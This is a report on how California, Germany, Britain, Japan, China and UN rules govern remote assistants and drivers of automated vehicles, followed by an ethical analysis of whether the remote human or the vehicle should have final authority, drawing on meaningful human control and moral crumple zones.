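The inspection company DEKRA wanted independent third parties to check the vehicles' safety, according to Lobbyregister's *Praxisorientierte Implementierung des Ordnungsrahmens Teleoperiertes Fahren im Sinne der Verkehrssicherheit* (2024). DEKRA would benefit from that work, but independent checks are still a good idea. The final regulation allows the federal vehicle authority to use outside inspectors but doesn't require it to.

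### California: drivers need a permit and advisers don't

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) describes them as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates testing under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles that operate on public roads outside a testing programme. The detailed requirements for remote operators described here come from Article 3.7, whose definitions also apply to deployment.

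The rules distinguish *remote assistants* from *remote drivers* along the same lines as SAE. An assistant may also tell the vehicle's system that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. Companies must meet different requirements for each role:

- A remote driver needs an individual permit from the DMV. They must have held a valid licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, and not have caused a crash that injured or killed anyone. A drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten years disqualifies them.
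- A remote assistant needs a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request they answer.
- For remote drivers, the company must assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce it. The section on assistants has no such requirement.

The last difference is hard to justify. An assistant who has answered requests for 11 hours may be just as tired as a remote driver, and a tired person can easily misread a picture.

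Neither section restricts where remote operators work or requires a Californian licence, though the company must record which jurisdiction issued each licence. This wording seems to allow a licence from the Philippines.

The definitions leave room for argument about who needs a permit. If Philip Koopman is right that a single input can make someone a driver, a person who tells a vehicle that a bus has its signals off might need a permit. The DMV clearly intends to count that person as an assistant, since it says that the vehicle keeps continuous control while it receives guidance.

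But the same rules go beyond guidance by requiring that assistants be able to immobilise the vehicle, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there without any automated functions. California's rule is the opposite of Germany's approach to stopping, because it lets the assistant prevent the vehicle from moving to a better place. Stopping in place is safer when someone may be under the car but worse when the car is on a railway crossing, so assistants need training in when to use this power.

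Operators must also follow instructions from emergency crews. The DMV based this duty on section 38751 of the state's vehicle code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. The wording is slightly unclear because it joins four abilities with "or": immobilising the vehicle, following instructions, letting an official move it, or moving it as directed. A company could therefore claim that it doesn't need all four. A firefighter would want the vehicle to move on request, whichever method the company chose.

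The DMV also prohibits remote operators of driverless lorries from choosing an alternative route using only an ordinary mapping app, because the app may send a heavy lorry down a road it can't legally use.

### Staffing, calls and tickets in California

Companies must tell the DMV how they decide how many assistants to have available at a given time, which is an obvious requirement after the San Francisco power cut. But the DMV sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum waiting time for a vehicle that needs help. A company could explain its staffing well and still have too few people on duty when traffic lights fail across the city.

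Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the trade site CDLLife. San Francisco's dispatchers once spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo, so this would be a large change if companies can meet the limit during a crisis. However, a quick answer helps only if the person who picks up can also get the car moved.

Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic rule. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal news site. Sending the notice to the company makes sense when its software was driving, but the DMV's definition covers only violations in "autonomous mode", when the automated system is driving. A car that a remote driver is steering doesn't seem to be in that mode, and it isn't in "conventional mode" either, because that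 requires a driver in the driver's seat. A police officer watching an empty car couldn't easily tell who should receive the ticket.

The DMV will learn more about stuck vehicles, but its definition of an "immobilization" leaves out many of them. The term covers only stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A taxi that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then leaves on a remote assistant's advice doesn't count. Waymo's vehicles drove on after over 96% of their long stops during the power cut, so almost none of those stops would have counted.

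In California, companies must at least describe the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant in their *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. Unlike Germany, California sets no limit on the delay. The DMV relies on the company to choose a safe figure and explain it.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* announces that the department can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or operation in bad weather. This could work well after a power cut, when the DMV could limit a company to the number of cars its remote staff can support instead of suspending the whole service.

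### Who asked California for what

The California DMV published its first draft in April 2025 and took comments for 45 days, then held two more rounds of 15 days each. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes the DMV made, but doesn't give the number of people or organisations that made each request below.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the DMV did |
|---|---|---|
| Commenters it doesn't identify | No individual permits for remote assistants | Dropped the permit |
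| Automated-vehicle companies | Definitions of assistants and drivers that match SAE's | Changed both definitions |
| Commenters concerned about vehicles built without ordinary controls | No requirement for emergency crews to be able to move every vehicle | Limited this to vehicles with an override system |
| Automated-vehicle companies | An end to reports on every "disengagement", when the system stops driving | Replaced them with reports on failures that affect driving |
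| Local transport agencies, accessibility advocates and shuttle makers | Permission for larger shuttles to carry passengers | Allowed some vehicles under 14,001 pounds, run by or with public bodies or universities |
| The Teamsters union | A decision by the legislature on driverless lorries | Allowed the lorries itself |

The DMV's reasons for dropping the assistants' permit were that assistants don't drive, and that they join and leave companies so often that individual permits would be a burden. The first reason has some merit, because the permit was mainly a way to check driving records, and a clean record is little evidence of how well someone interprets a video. High turnover is a weaker reason, because it means more of the assistants on duty will be new, which makes it more important for someone outside the company to check their training.

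The change also shows how much a company's costs depend on the definition, since every assistant would need a permit and a suitable record if guidance counted as driving.

The Teamsters called the decision on lorries "reckless" and promised legal action, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. The union also accused the DMV of making policy "behind closed doors", which seems unfair after three rounds of public comment. The union's better argument is that elected politicians should decide a question that affects so many jobs, although the legislature passed bills requiring a person on board and the governor vetoed them.

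A second California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, issues the permits that companies need to carry paying passengers. One of its commissioners proposed new passenger-service rules on 4 September 2026, but they have no legal force until the commission votes for them. Splitting regulation between two agencies makes some sense, because one can concentrate on the vehicle and the other on the service. But a remote operator who leaves a passenger stranded in traffic is a problem for both agencies, and each could expect the other to deal with it.

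### Federal regulators and cars without steering wheels

The federal regulator, NHTSA, has mostly dealt with the vehicle itself. On 30 July 2026, it cleared Zoox to charge for rides in taxis with no steering wheel, once the company has state and local approval. A month earlier, it had proposed a rule to allow automated vehicles without brake pedals, and the proposal was still pending at the end of July (Associated Press, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, ABC News, 2026).

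Both measures make remote operators more important, though neither is about them. When a Waymo blocked a shooting scene in Austin, a police officer could get in and drive it away. Nobody can do that with a car that has no steering wheel, so if its software fails, moving it may require a remote operator or a tow truck. Zoox told Markey that its remote operators can't drive its vehicles. A federal requirement for some way to move such a vehicle, even if only a low-speed control for emergency crews, would close this gap.

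Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had provided no data to support its promises. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said steering wheels and mirrors weren't really necessary in these vehicles, and that the agency acts quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour. His argument is reasonable for ordinary driving, which the system handles itself, but it is less relevant to what happens once the system can't continue on its own.

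The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, wants better data. It points out that most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. There is also no clear standard for which incidents companies must report.

### Britain: a licence for the company

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A vehicle can still meet this definition if a remote operator waits for its requests, but not if the operator watches that one vehicle with a foot above a brake pedal.

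The rule stops a company from calling a vehicle self-driving while relying on a person to keep it safe. It might also discourage companies from watching their vehicles more closely in bad weather, because close watching could change the vehicles' legal status. That would depend on whether the operator was ready to intervene in the driving or was only monitoring the service.

For journeys with nobody responsible on board, the Act provides for licensed operators, which are companies rather than individual employees, to be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. The government can set detailed requirements later by regulation. British regulators would therefore rely mainly on a company to organise its control room well, and could act against its licence if it didn't. This approach suits a failure like Waymo's in the power cut, where no individual operator was to blame for the queue.

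Remote driving raises different questions, because a person controls the vehicle. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, covered it in *Remote Driving* (2023). It recommended:

- banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless there is a safety driver in the vehicle or the company has special permission;
- creating a licensing system for companies in the longer term;
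- banning remote driving from abroad until suitable international agreements are in place;
- holding remote drivers to the same criminal law as other drivers, but not for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection;
- compensating victims without requiring them to prove who was at fault.

The Commission worried mainly that the law would be hard to enforce against people driving remotely from abroad. British police can't simply arrest someone in another country who has driven dangerously in Leeds. This is a stronger objection than drivers' lack of local knowledge, which training can fix. It is a weaker objection to remote assistance, because a regulator can punish the licensed company at home.

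The protection for remote drivers would address the fear of the driver in the Oxford study who expected to go to jail if a component failed. It would also give companies a reason to keep good records of the connection, because those records could determine whether the employee or the company was responsible.

### Japan, China and the United Nations

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 under an amended Road Traffic Act. A company running such a service needs a permit from the local public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who can be in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring desk. If the monitoring equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must take steps to end the automated journey.

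In its trial guidelines of December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed a fully automated taxi to operate without anyone on board if the city government agreed and the company had at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Regulators have reportedly relaxed that ratio since.

Requiring one operator for every three vehicles would mean having 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, compared with about 70 at Waymo. That would greatly reduce the risk of a long queue in a power cut, but a company with very reliable vehicles would have to pay for as many operators as one whose vehicles constantly get stuck. Regulators could avoid this by instead limiting how long vehicles may wait for help, but they would also need to test whether the company could meet that limit when hundreds of vehicles called at once.

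The United Nations' Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, its Article 34 bis has treated that requirement as met if the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical rules and its law on operating such systems, but only within that country. The article lets each government decide what a remote operator may do, which is one reason Germany and Britain can have such different rules.

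### Why regulators find it hard to certify these vehicles

Regulators would have less need for rules about remote operators if they could be sure how well a vehicle would handle every situation. *What are the barriers to responsibly certifying ADS on Dutch roads?* (Anand, 2024) examines why that assurance is hard to get. It is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, done with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW.

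Anand interviewed 21 people, including regulators, developers, academics and consultants, chosen to cover different stages in the life of an automated driving system. He broke the transcripts into short units, grouped these into themes, and then asked five stakeholders to help rank the resulting barriers by severity and complexity.

The barriers fall roughly into problems with the regulator, the rules and the evidence. The regulator needs more in-house expertise and better coordination with other agencies. Technology changes faster than regulation, and nobody has settled what counts as "safe enough". The problems with evidence include too little testing on real roads and the need for better monitoring of vehicles in use.

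California's DMV says no single overarching safety standard exists, so it doesn't prescribe one. Each company must instead describe the standards and methods it used, and the DMV may hire outside experts to review the description. This gives companies room to improve their systems, but it requires the DMV's staff to recognise a weak argument in a long technical document. Anand's finding about in-house expertise is relevant because an agency that can't judge the evidence may end up relying on the company's confidence.

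Interviewees also pointed to public trust and to how unpredictably people interact with automated systems. Anand recommends that RDW involve a wider range of stakeholders and adapt its procedures more quickly. These aims can conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer. California took a year to move from its first draft to final rules, and both the power cut and the Austin school-bus case occurred during that year.

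Twenty-one interviews can identify barriers but can't establish how much each one delays certification. RDW also had an interest in the subject, and its staff would probably welcome a recommendation to give the regulator more resources. But they weren't alone in seeing a need for better monitoring. The American insurers' institute made much the same complaint about crash data two years later, when driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several cities.

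## Should the remote operator or the vehicle have the last word?

Neither the remote operator nor the vehicle should have the last word in every situation. The operator is usually better at working out why an animal or a police officer is in the road, while the vehicle is usually better at measuring the distance to a wall. A rule that always favours one of them will sometimes favour the one with less information. Giving the operator more power also doesn't settle who should be held responsible for a mistake.

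Most proposals resemble one of four positions:

- **The human may always override.** AutoX seemed to hold this view in 2018, when it wrote that remote staff could overwrite the system's decisions. Lütge and colleagues held it for people inside vehicles up to Level 3.
- **The human advises and the vehicle decides.** Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Aurora, Motional and May Mobility told Senator Markey that this is how they work.
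- **Either may stop the vehicle, but neither may force it to move.** None of the companies that answered Markey describes its policy this way. Germany's rules for technical supervisors come closest, because the supervisor can shut the vehicle down and the vehicle must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre.
- **Authority depends on speed and situation.** Tesla allows remote driving only up to 10 mph, after other methods have failed. Tener and Lanir would let an operator override a "logical" constraint but not a physical obstacle.

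### The human may always override

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, described this position as part of a prevailing rhetoric. Keeping a "human in the loop" is supposed to guarantee that human judgement can always trump automation, according to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. The best argument for the position has four premises:

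1. The vehicle requests help because its own system can't deal with the scene.
2. A person understands such a scene better than the system does.
3. Whoever understands the scene better should decide.
4. People can fairly answer for an outcome only if they could have changed it.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a good reason to doubt that people understand the scene better than automated systems do. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water, so they overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

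A defender of operator authority can reply that the operators needed a better display, not less authority. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, although the automated system had that information. This reply is fair for a power plant, where engineers can add a gauge, but less convincing for a remote operator, who would still have to judge distances from video while the vehicle measures them. People may understand the meaning of a scene better than the vehicle does, but that doesn't justify an override in every case.

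The premise about answering for outcomes is sound, but a rule that names a human as the final authority doesn't guarantee that the human has control. US aviation regulations make the pilot "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of an aircraft. In normal flight, however, an Airbus's computers can override the pilot. Elish objects that pilots now share control with machines but still carry the responsibility.

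### The human advises and the vehicle decides

One reason to give the vehicle the last word is that its sensors are at the scene, while the operator sees it through cameras and with a delay. VICE's *Who's Really Driving Your Tesla Robotaxi?* gives these as the main reasons other companies don't let their systems give up control. An operator who bypasses the safety checks also creates an untested situation. And a vehicle that wrongly follows an instruction may hit someone, while wrongly rejecting one usually just leaves it where it is.

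Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, says a vehicle on the road must be able to operate safely with or without remote human support, according to the Indonesian news site JawaPos in *Tesla Akui Robotaxi Masih Dikendalikan Manusia Jarak Jauh, Regulator AS Pertanyakan Transparansi* (2026). If a system meets that standard, remote advice can help a passenger get home sooner, but safety does not depend on it.

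The premise about information fails when the vehicle asks the operator a question and can't check the answer. In the Austin school-bus case, for example, the operator's advice apparently determined what the car did.

A company could reply that the vehicle still checks for anything solid in its path. That is a good safeguard, but the company would be conceding that the human decides some questions, whatever it calls the job. A vehicle that passes a loading school bus because the remote operator gave it a wrong answer also falls short of Urmson's standard.

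### Either may stop, neither may force a move

One argument for giving both the operator and the vehicle a veto is that it makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely. Suppose each wrongly approves one dangerous manoeuvre in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in 10,000. Requiring both to agree before the vehicle moves makes sense because a stopped vehicle is usually safer than a moving one.

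These numbers are invented, and the mistakes may not be independent. An operator who sees a path the software has already drawn may approve it just because it looks finished. Designers could reduce this problem by having the operator assess the scene before the path appears, though each request would then take longer.

A more serious objection is that stopping is not always safer, and two vetoes produce more needless stops. If each side wrongly refuses a safe manoeuvre in five cases out of 100, and those mistakes are also independent, the vehicle will stay put needlessly in almost ten. A needless stop might leave it on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

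Supporters of the rule could let a firefighter or police officer at the scene move the vehicle. That works if one is there and the vehicle has controls they can use. Otherwise, the rule needs an exception that lets either the operator or the vehicle override the other for a short move, and who has the last word then depends on the situation after all.

### Authority depends on speed and situation

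This position has three premises. People and vehicles are good at different things. A mistake usually does less harm at low speed, since a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. And designers can decide in advance whether the operator or the vehicle should prevail in each situation.

Airline pilots already share authority with collision-avoidance systems in this way, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they may overrule it in some cases, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding the system on that plane.

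Deciding in advance who should prevail is harder for road vehicles. Tener and Lanir class a shadow as a logical constraint and a deep puddle as a physical obstacle. But the operator and the vehicle may disagree about whether a dark patch is a shadow or a puddle, and a rule based on these classes can't be applied until somebody settles which it is. Designers can partly avoid this problem by using conditions that both sides can measure, such as speed and network delay. Germany, for example, lowers the maximum speed for remote driving as the delay grows.

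Changing who is in charge can also confuse people. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the plane had switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control with fewer protections. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At one point two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

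In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied shared authority in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 overtook traffic at 50 km/h while the automation, without warning, steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together. In the other, the automation gave way whenever the driver turned the wheel with enough force. Drivers felt they had less meaningful control when the automation resisted them or seemed to be aiming for something else. George and colleagues recommend making it clear who has authority, though they treat their results as preliminary.

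Those drivers could at least feel the wheel push back. A remote operator who clicks a command gets no such signal, so the screen has to show who is in control. Tener and Lanir's prototype displayed "Vehicle", "Remote Assistant" or "Remote Driver", but one experienced participant still thought control had passed to the passenger.

### Meaningful control in thirty seconds

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory of meaningful human control mainly for autonomous weapons. They started from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can undermine the first condition, and brainwashing can undermine the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people acting through machines. They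 say human presence is not enough for meaningful control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

The *tracking* condition requires a vehicle to respond to the relevant facts as well as to human reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

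Suppose a remote operator connects to a stopped taxi, answers a question about the lights on a bus ahead, and is helping another vehicle thirty seconds later. Tracking can fail in two ways. The operator may base the answer on the cars driving past instead of on the lights, so even a correct answer doesn't track the facts. Or the operator may notice a child who looks ready to run, but the screen offers only "Yes" and "No", so the operator can't give the vehicle that reason to wait.

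Meaningful human control doesn't require that the operator always be able to override the vehicle, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should follow, and designers and lawmakers are among the candidates. A taxi that refuses to pass a loading school bus, even if its operator tells it to go, may be under better human control than one that obeys, because it follows the lawmakers' reason for making traffic stop. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the human goals a system follows can be bad.

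Under the *tracing* condition, the person who understands the system may be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Likewise, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let the pilot act properly in an emergency.

An operator who takes the next request from a queue can't inspect each vehicle first. With thirty seconds to decide, they can be responsible for looking carefully and for admitting when they aren't sure. They didn't choose the cameras, the wording of the question or the length of the shift, so the people who designed the job are responsible for those. Besides naming a manager, the company needs someone who knows what its vehicles and operators can really do.

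Meaningful human control is hard to check from records. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found that simulator data could show some aspects of tracking, but that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing. A log of an operator's clicks would have the same limitation, because it shows what the operator ordered but not whether they understood the vehicle. Suryana regards meaningful human control as a guide to design, not a state a system can fully reach. Regulators would therefore have to turn it into specific requirements, such as a way for the operator to answer "I can't tell".

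### When the operator takes the blame

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Such a gap might arise if a taxi kills a cyclist after an operator approves its path, but everyone involved acted reasonably. In this example, the operator looked carefully and saw a clear road, the engineers tested the software well and couldn't have foreseen the failure, and the managers had enough trained staff on duty.

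The law can fill part of this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require little more than causing the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The cyclist's family could therefore receive compensation even if nobody deserved punishment. The absence of punishment is not necessarily unjust, since even a well-maintained tyre can burst, but it is unjust if the company could have found the fault and avoided looking for it.

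Elish is concerned with the opposite mistake, in which a person with little control takes the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her main driving example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The software did not recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's software controlled the car. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash, so she probably deserved some of the blame, but attention moved too quickly to the driver and away from the people who had disabled the braking.

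Elish thinks moral crumple zones are likely to form soon after a widely publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. A serious robotaxi crash would probably be in the news within hours, before anyone outside the company had seen what was on the operator's screen.

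The way authorities certify a machine can also mean that only the human can be found at fault. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot officially works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the fault must be the pilot's. A fleet company could similarly argue that its system requested help and used the answer as designed, so the operator caused the crash.

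Giving a remote operator more authority closes a responsibility gap only if the operator also gets the time, information and training to use it. If Waymo had let its Austin operator steer, but with the same pictures and the same few seconds, it would have been easier to blame the operator, but the bus would have been no easier to see and the danger would have remained.

Taking authority away from operators doesn't necessarily protect them either. A company can tell regulators that its operators only advise, then blame a crash on an operator's bad advice. It would be fairer for the operator to share the blame only if a careful, properly trained person with the same screen and the same amount of time would have done better. Otherwise, the company should answer for having designed the job that way.

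### What eleven experts agreed on

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, describe a workshop at Delft University of Technology for 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, companies and government agencies. They date the workshop to June 2025, which must be a mistake because the paper came out that February. After a presentation on meaningful human control, the participants discussed in small groups where such control was lacking and what their organisations could do about it.

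The participants generally agreed on every point in the paper, though they didn't rank them. They thought that drivers of Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles often lack meaningful control because they misunderstand their role or trust the system too much. They considered it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene when needed. They also said that manufacturers overstate what their vehicles can do, that competition is pushing companies to move faster than regulators, and that vehicles lack adequate backups for when a person fails to respond.

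They distinguished the party the law holds responsible from the party that is really responsible. This is close to Elish's concern, because a rule can make an operator liable without giving them any real control.

The group recommended three actions:

- Governments, manufacturers and researchers should form learning communities, preferably around a specific use such as lorries or public transport.
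- Authorities should assess drivers repeatedly instead of relying on one driving test.
- They should also keep certifying vehicles as the software changes.

Repeated assessment would also suit remote operators, because an update can change which questions a vehicle sends them and what it does with the answers.

The workshop is weak evidence on who should have the last word, because participants mostly discussed drivers inside the vehicle. Remote intervention appears only briefly, in Calvert and Zgonnikov's own discussion. Participants had also accepted an invitation to discuss meaningful human control and first heard a talk on its importance, so it is unsurprising that they agreed it was important.

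### An animal, a wall and a flooded street

Tener and Lanir use two cases to argue that neither the operator nor the vehicle should always have the last word. In one, an animal blocks the lane and the vehicle can't get past without crossing a solid line. They think the vehicle should cross if the operator gives permission. In the other, an operator directs the vehicle into a wall, and they think the vehicle should refuse.

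Neither case is very difficult. In a harder one, there are good reasons on both sides. After a storm, a taxi carrying a passenger stops at water across the street, with an ambulance waiting behind it. The operator has just watched another car get through and tells the taxi to go on. The taxi's system rejects the command because its map shows a dip in the road and its sensors can't measure the depth of the water. The other car may have been higher off the ground than the taxi, but the map may be out of date.

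| Position | Animal and solid line | Wall | Flooded street |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human may always override | Crosses the line | Hits the wall unless the operator notices in time | Drives into the water |
| The human advises, the vehicle decides | Crosses if the system accepts permission to break the rule | Refuses | Stays |
| Either may stop, neither may force a move | Crosses if both agree | Refuses | Stays |
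| Authority depends on the situation | Crosses, because the operator may lift a traffic rule | Refuses, if the rule protects against physical obstacles | Depends on whether the water counts as an obstacle |

In the animal case, all four positions allow the vehicle to cross, so they differ mainly over who decides when it is safe. The operator can judge that the animal won't move, while the vehicle is better placed to choose a gap in the oncoming traffic. Tener and Lanir ask who would be liable for an accident but don't answer. It would be reasonable to hold the operator responsible for permitting a crossing, and the company responsible if the system failed to detect an approaching car.

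The wall case is a strong argument against an unlimited human override. Tesla's remote operator did something similar in the Austin fence crash. A vehicle that won't drive into anything it detects as solid will sometimes stop for steam or a plastic sheet. The result is usually a delay, which seems acceptable in exchange for avoiding real walls and limiting what an attacker could make the vehicle do.

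The flooded street is a harder case. Tener and Lanir would let the vehicle refuse to enter a deep puddle, but the operator says this one is shallow. Driving slowly would not help much, because water can disable a slow car too. The best solution may be one that neither side has proposed, such as backing up far enough for the ambulance to turn round. If that is impossible, keeping the taxi out of the water seems right when the passenger could become trapped. It is less clearly right if the passenger can get out first and a patient's life depends on the ambulance getting through.

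### Who errs less, and who should answer

Some of these disputes are about facts. The most important factual question is whether the operator or the vehicle is right more often when the two disagree. Overall crash rates don't measure this, because they mostly reflect ordinary traffic.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 cases in which the operator said "go" and the vehicle refused, and finds that the operator was right in 950. If the operator had the last word, there would be 50 dangerous moves. If the vehicle had it, there would be 950 needless waits. The operator should then prevail only if a dangerous move is, on average, less than 19 times as bad as a needless wait. If *p* is the share of cases in which the operator is right, the general condition is:

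*harm of a dangerous move ÷ harm of a needless wait < p ÷ (1 − p)*

The right-hand side is a factual matter that a company could estimate from its records, but the left-hand side also requires a value judgement. Not every dangerous move injures someone, and some waits delay an ambulance, but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience to many people justifies a risk of serious injury to one. Two people could therefore agree on the error rates and still disagree about whether the operator or the vehicle should have the last word.

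Better data could also show whether operators and vehicles make mistakes independently of each other, and whether operators stay alert late in a shift. Even then, not everyone would agree that the safer party should decide. Some of the Basel experts thought a machine deciding to kill was worse in kind than a human doing so. They could want a human to decide, without contradicting themselves, even if the human made more mistakes.

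Who should answer for harm also depends partly on values. Investigators can establish what the operator saw and whether the vehicle could have refused. Their findings can show that blaming the operator would be unfair, but not whether a company should pay for a failure nobody could have foreseen. Even if a society gives the operator the last word, it can make companies pay because they profit from the service and can insure against its risks.
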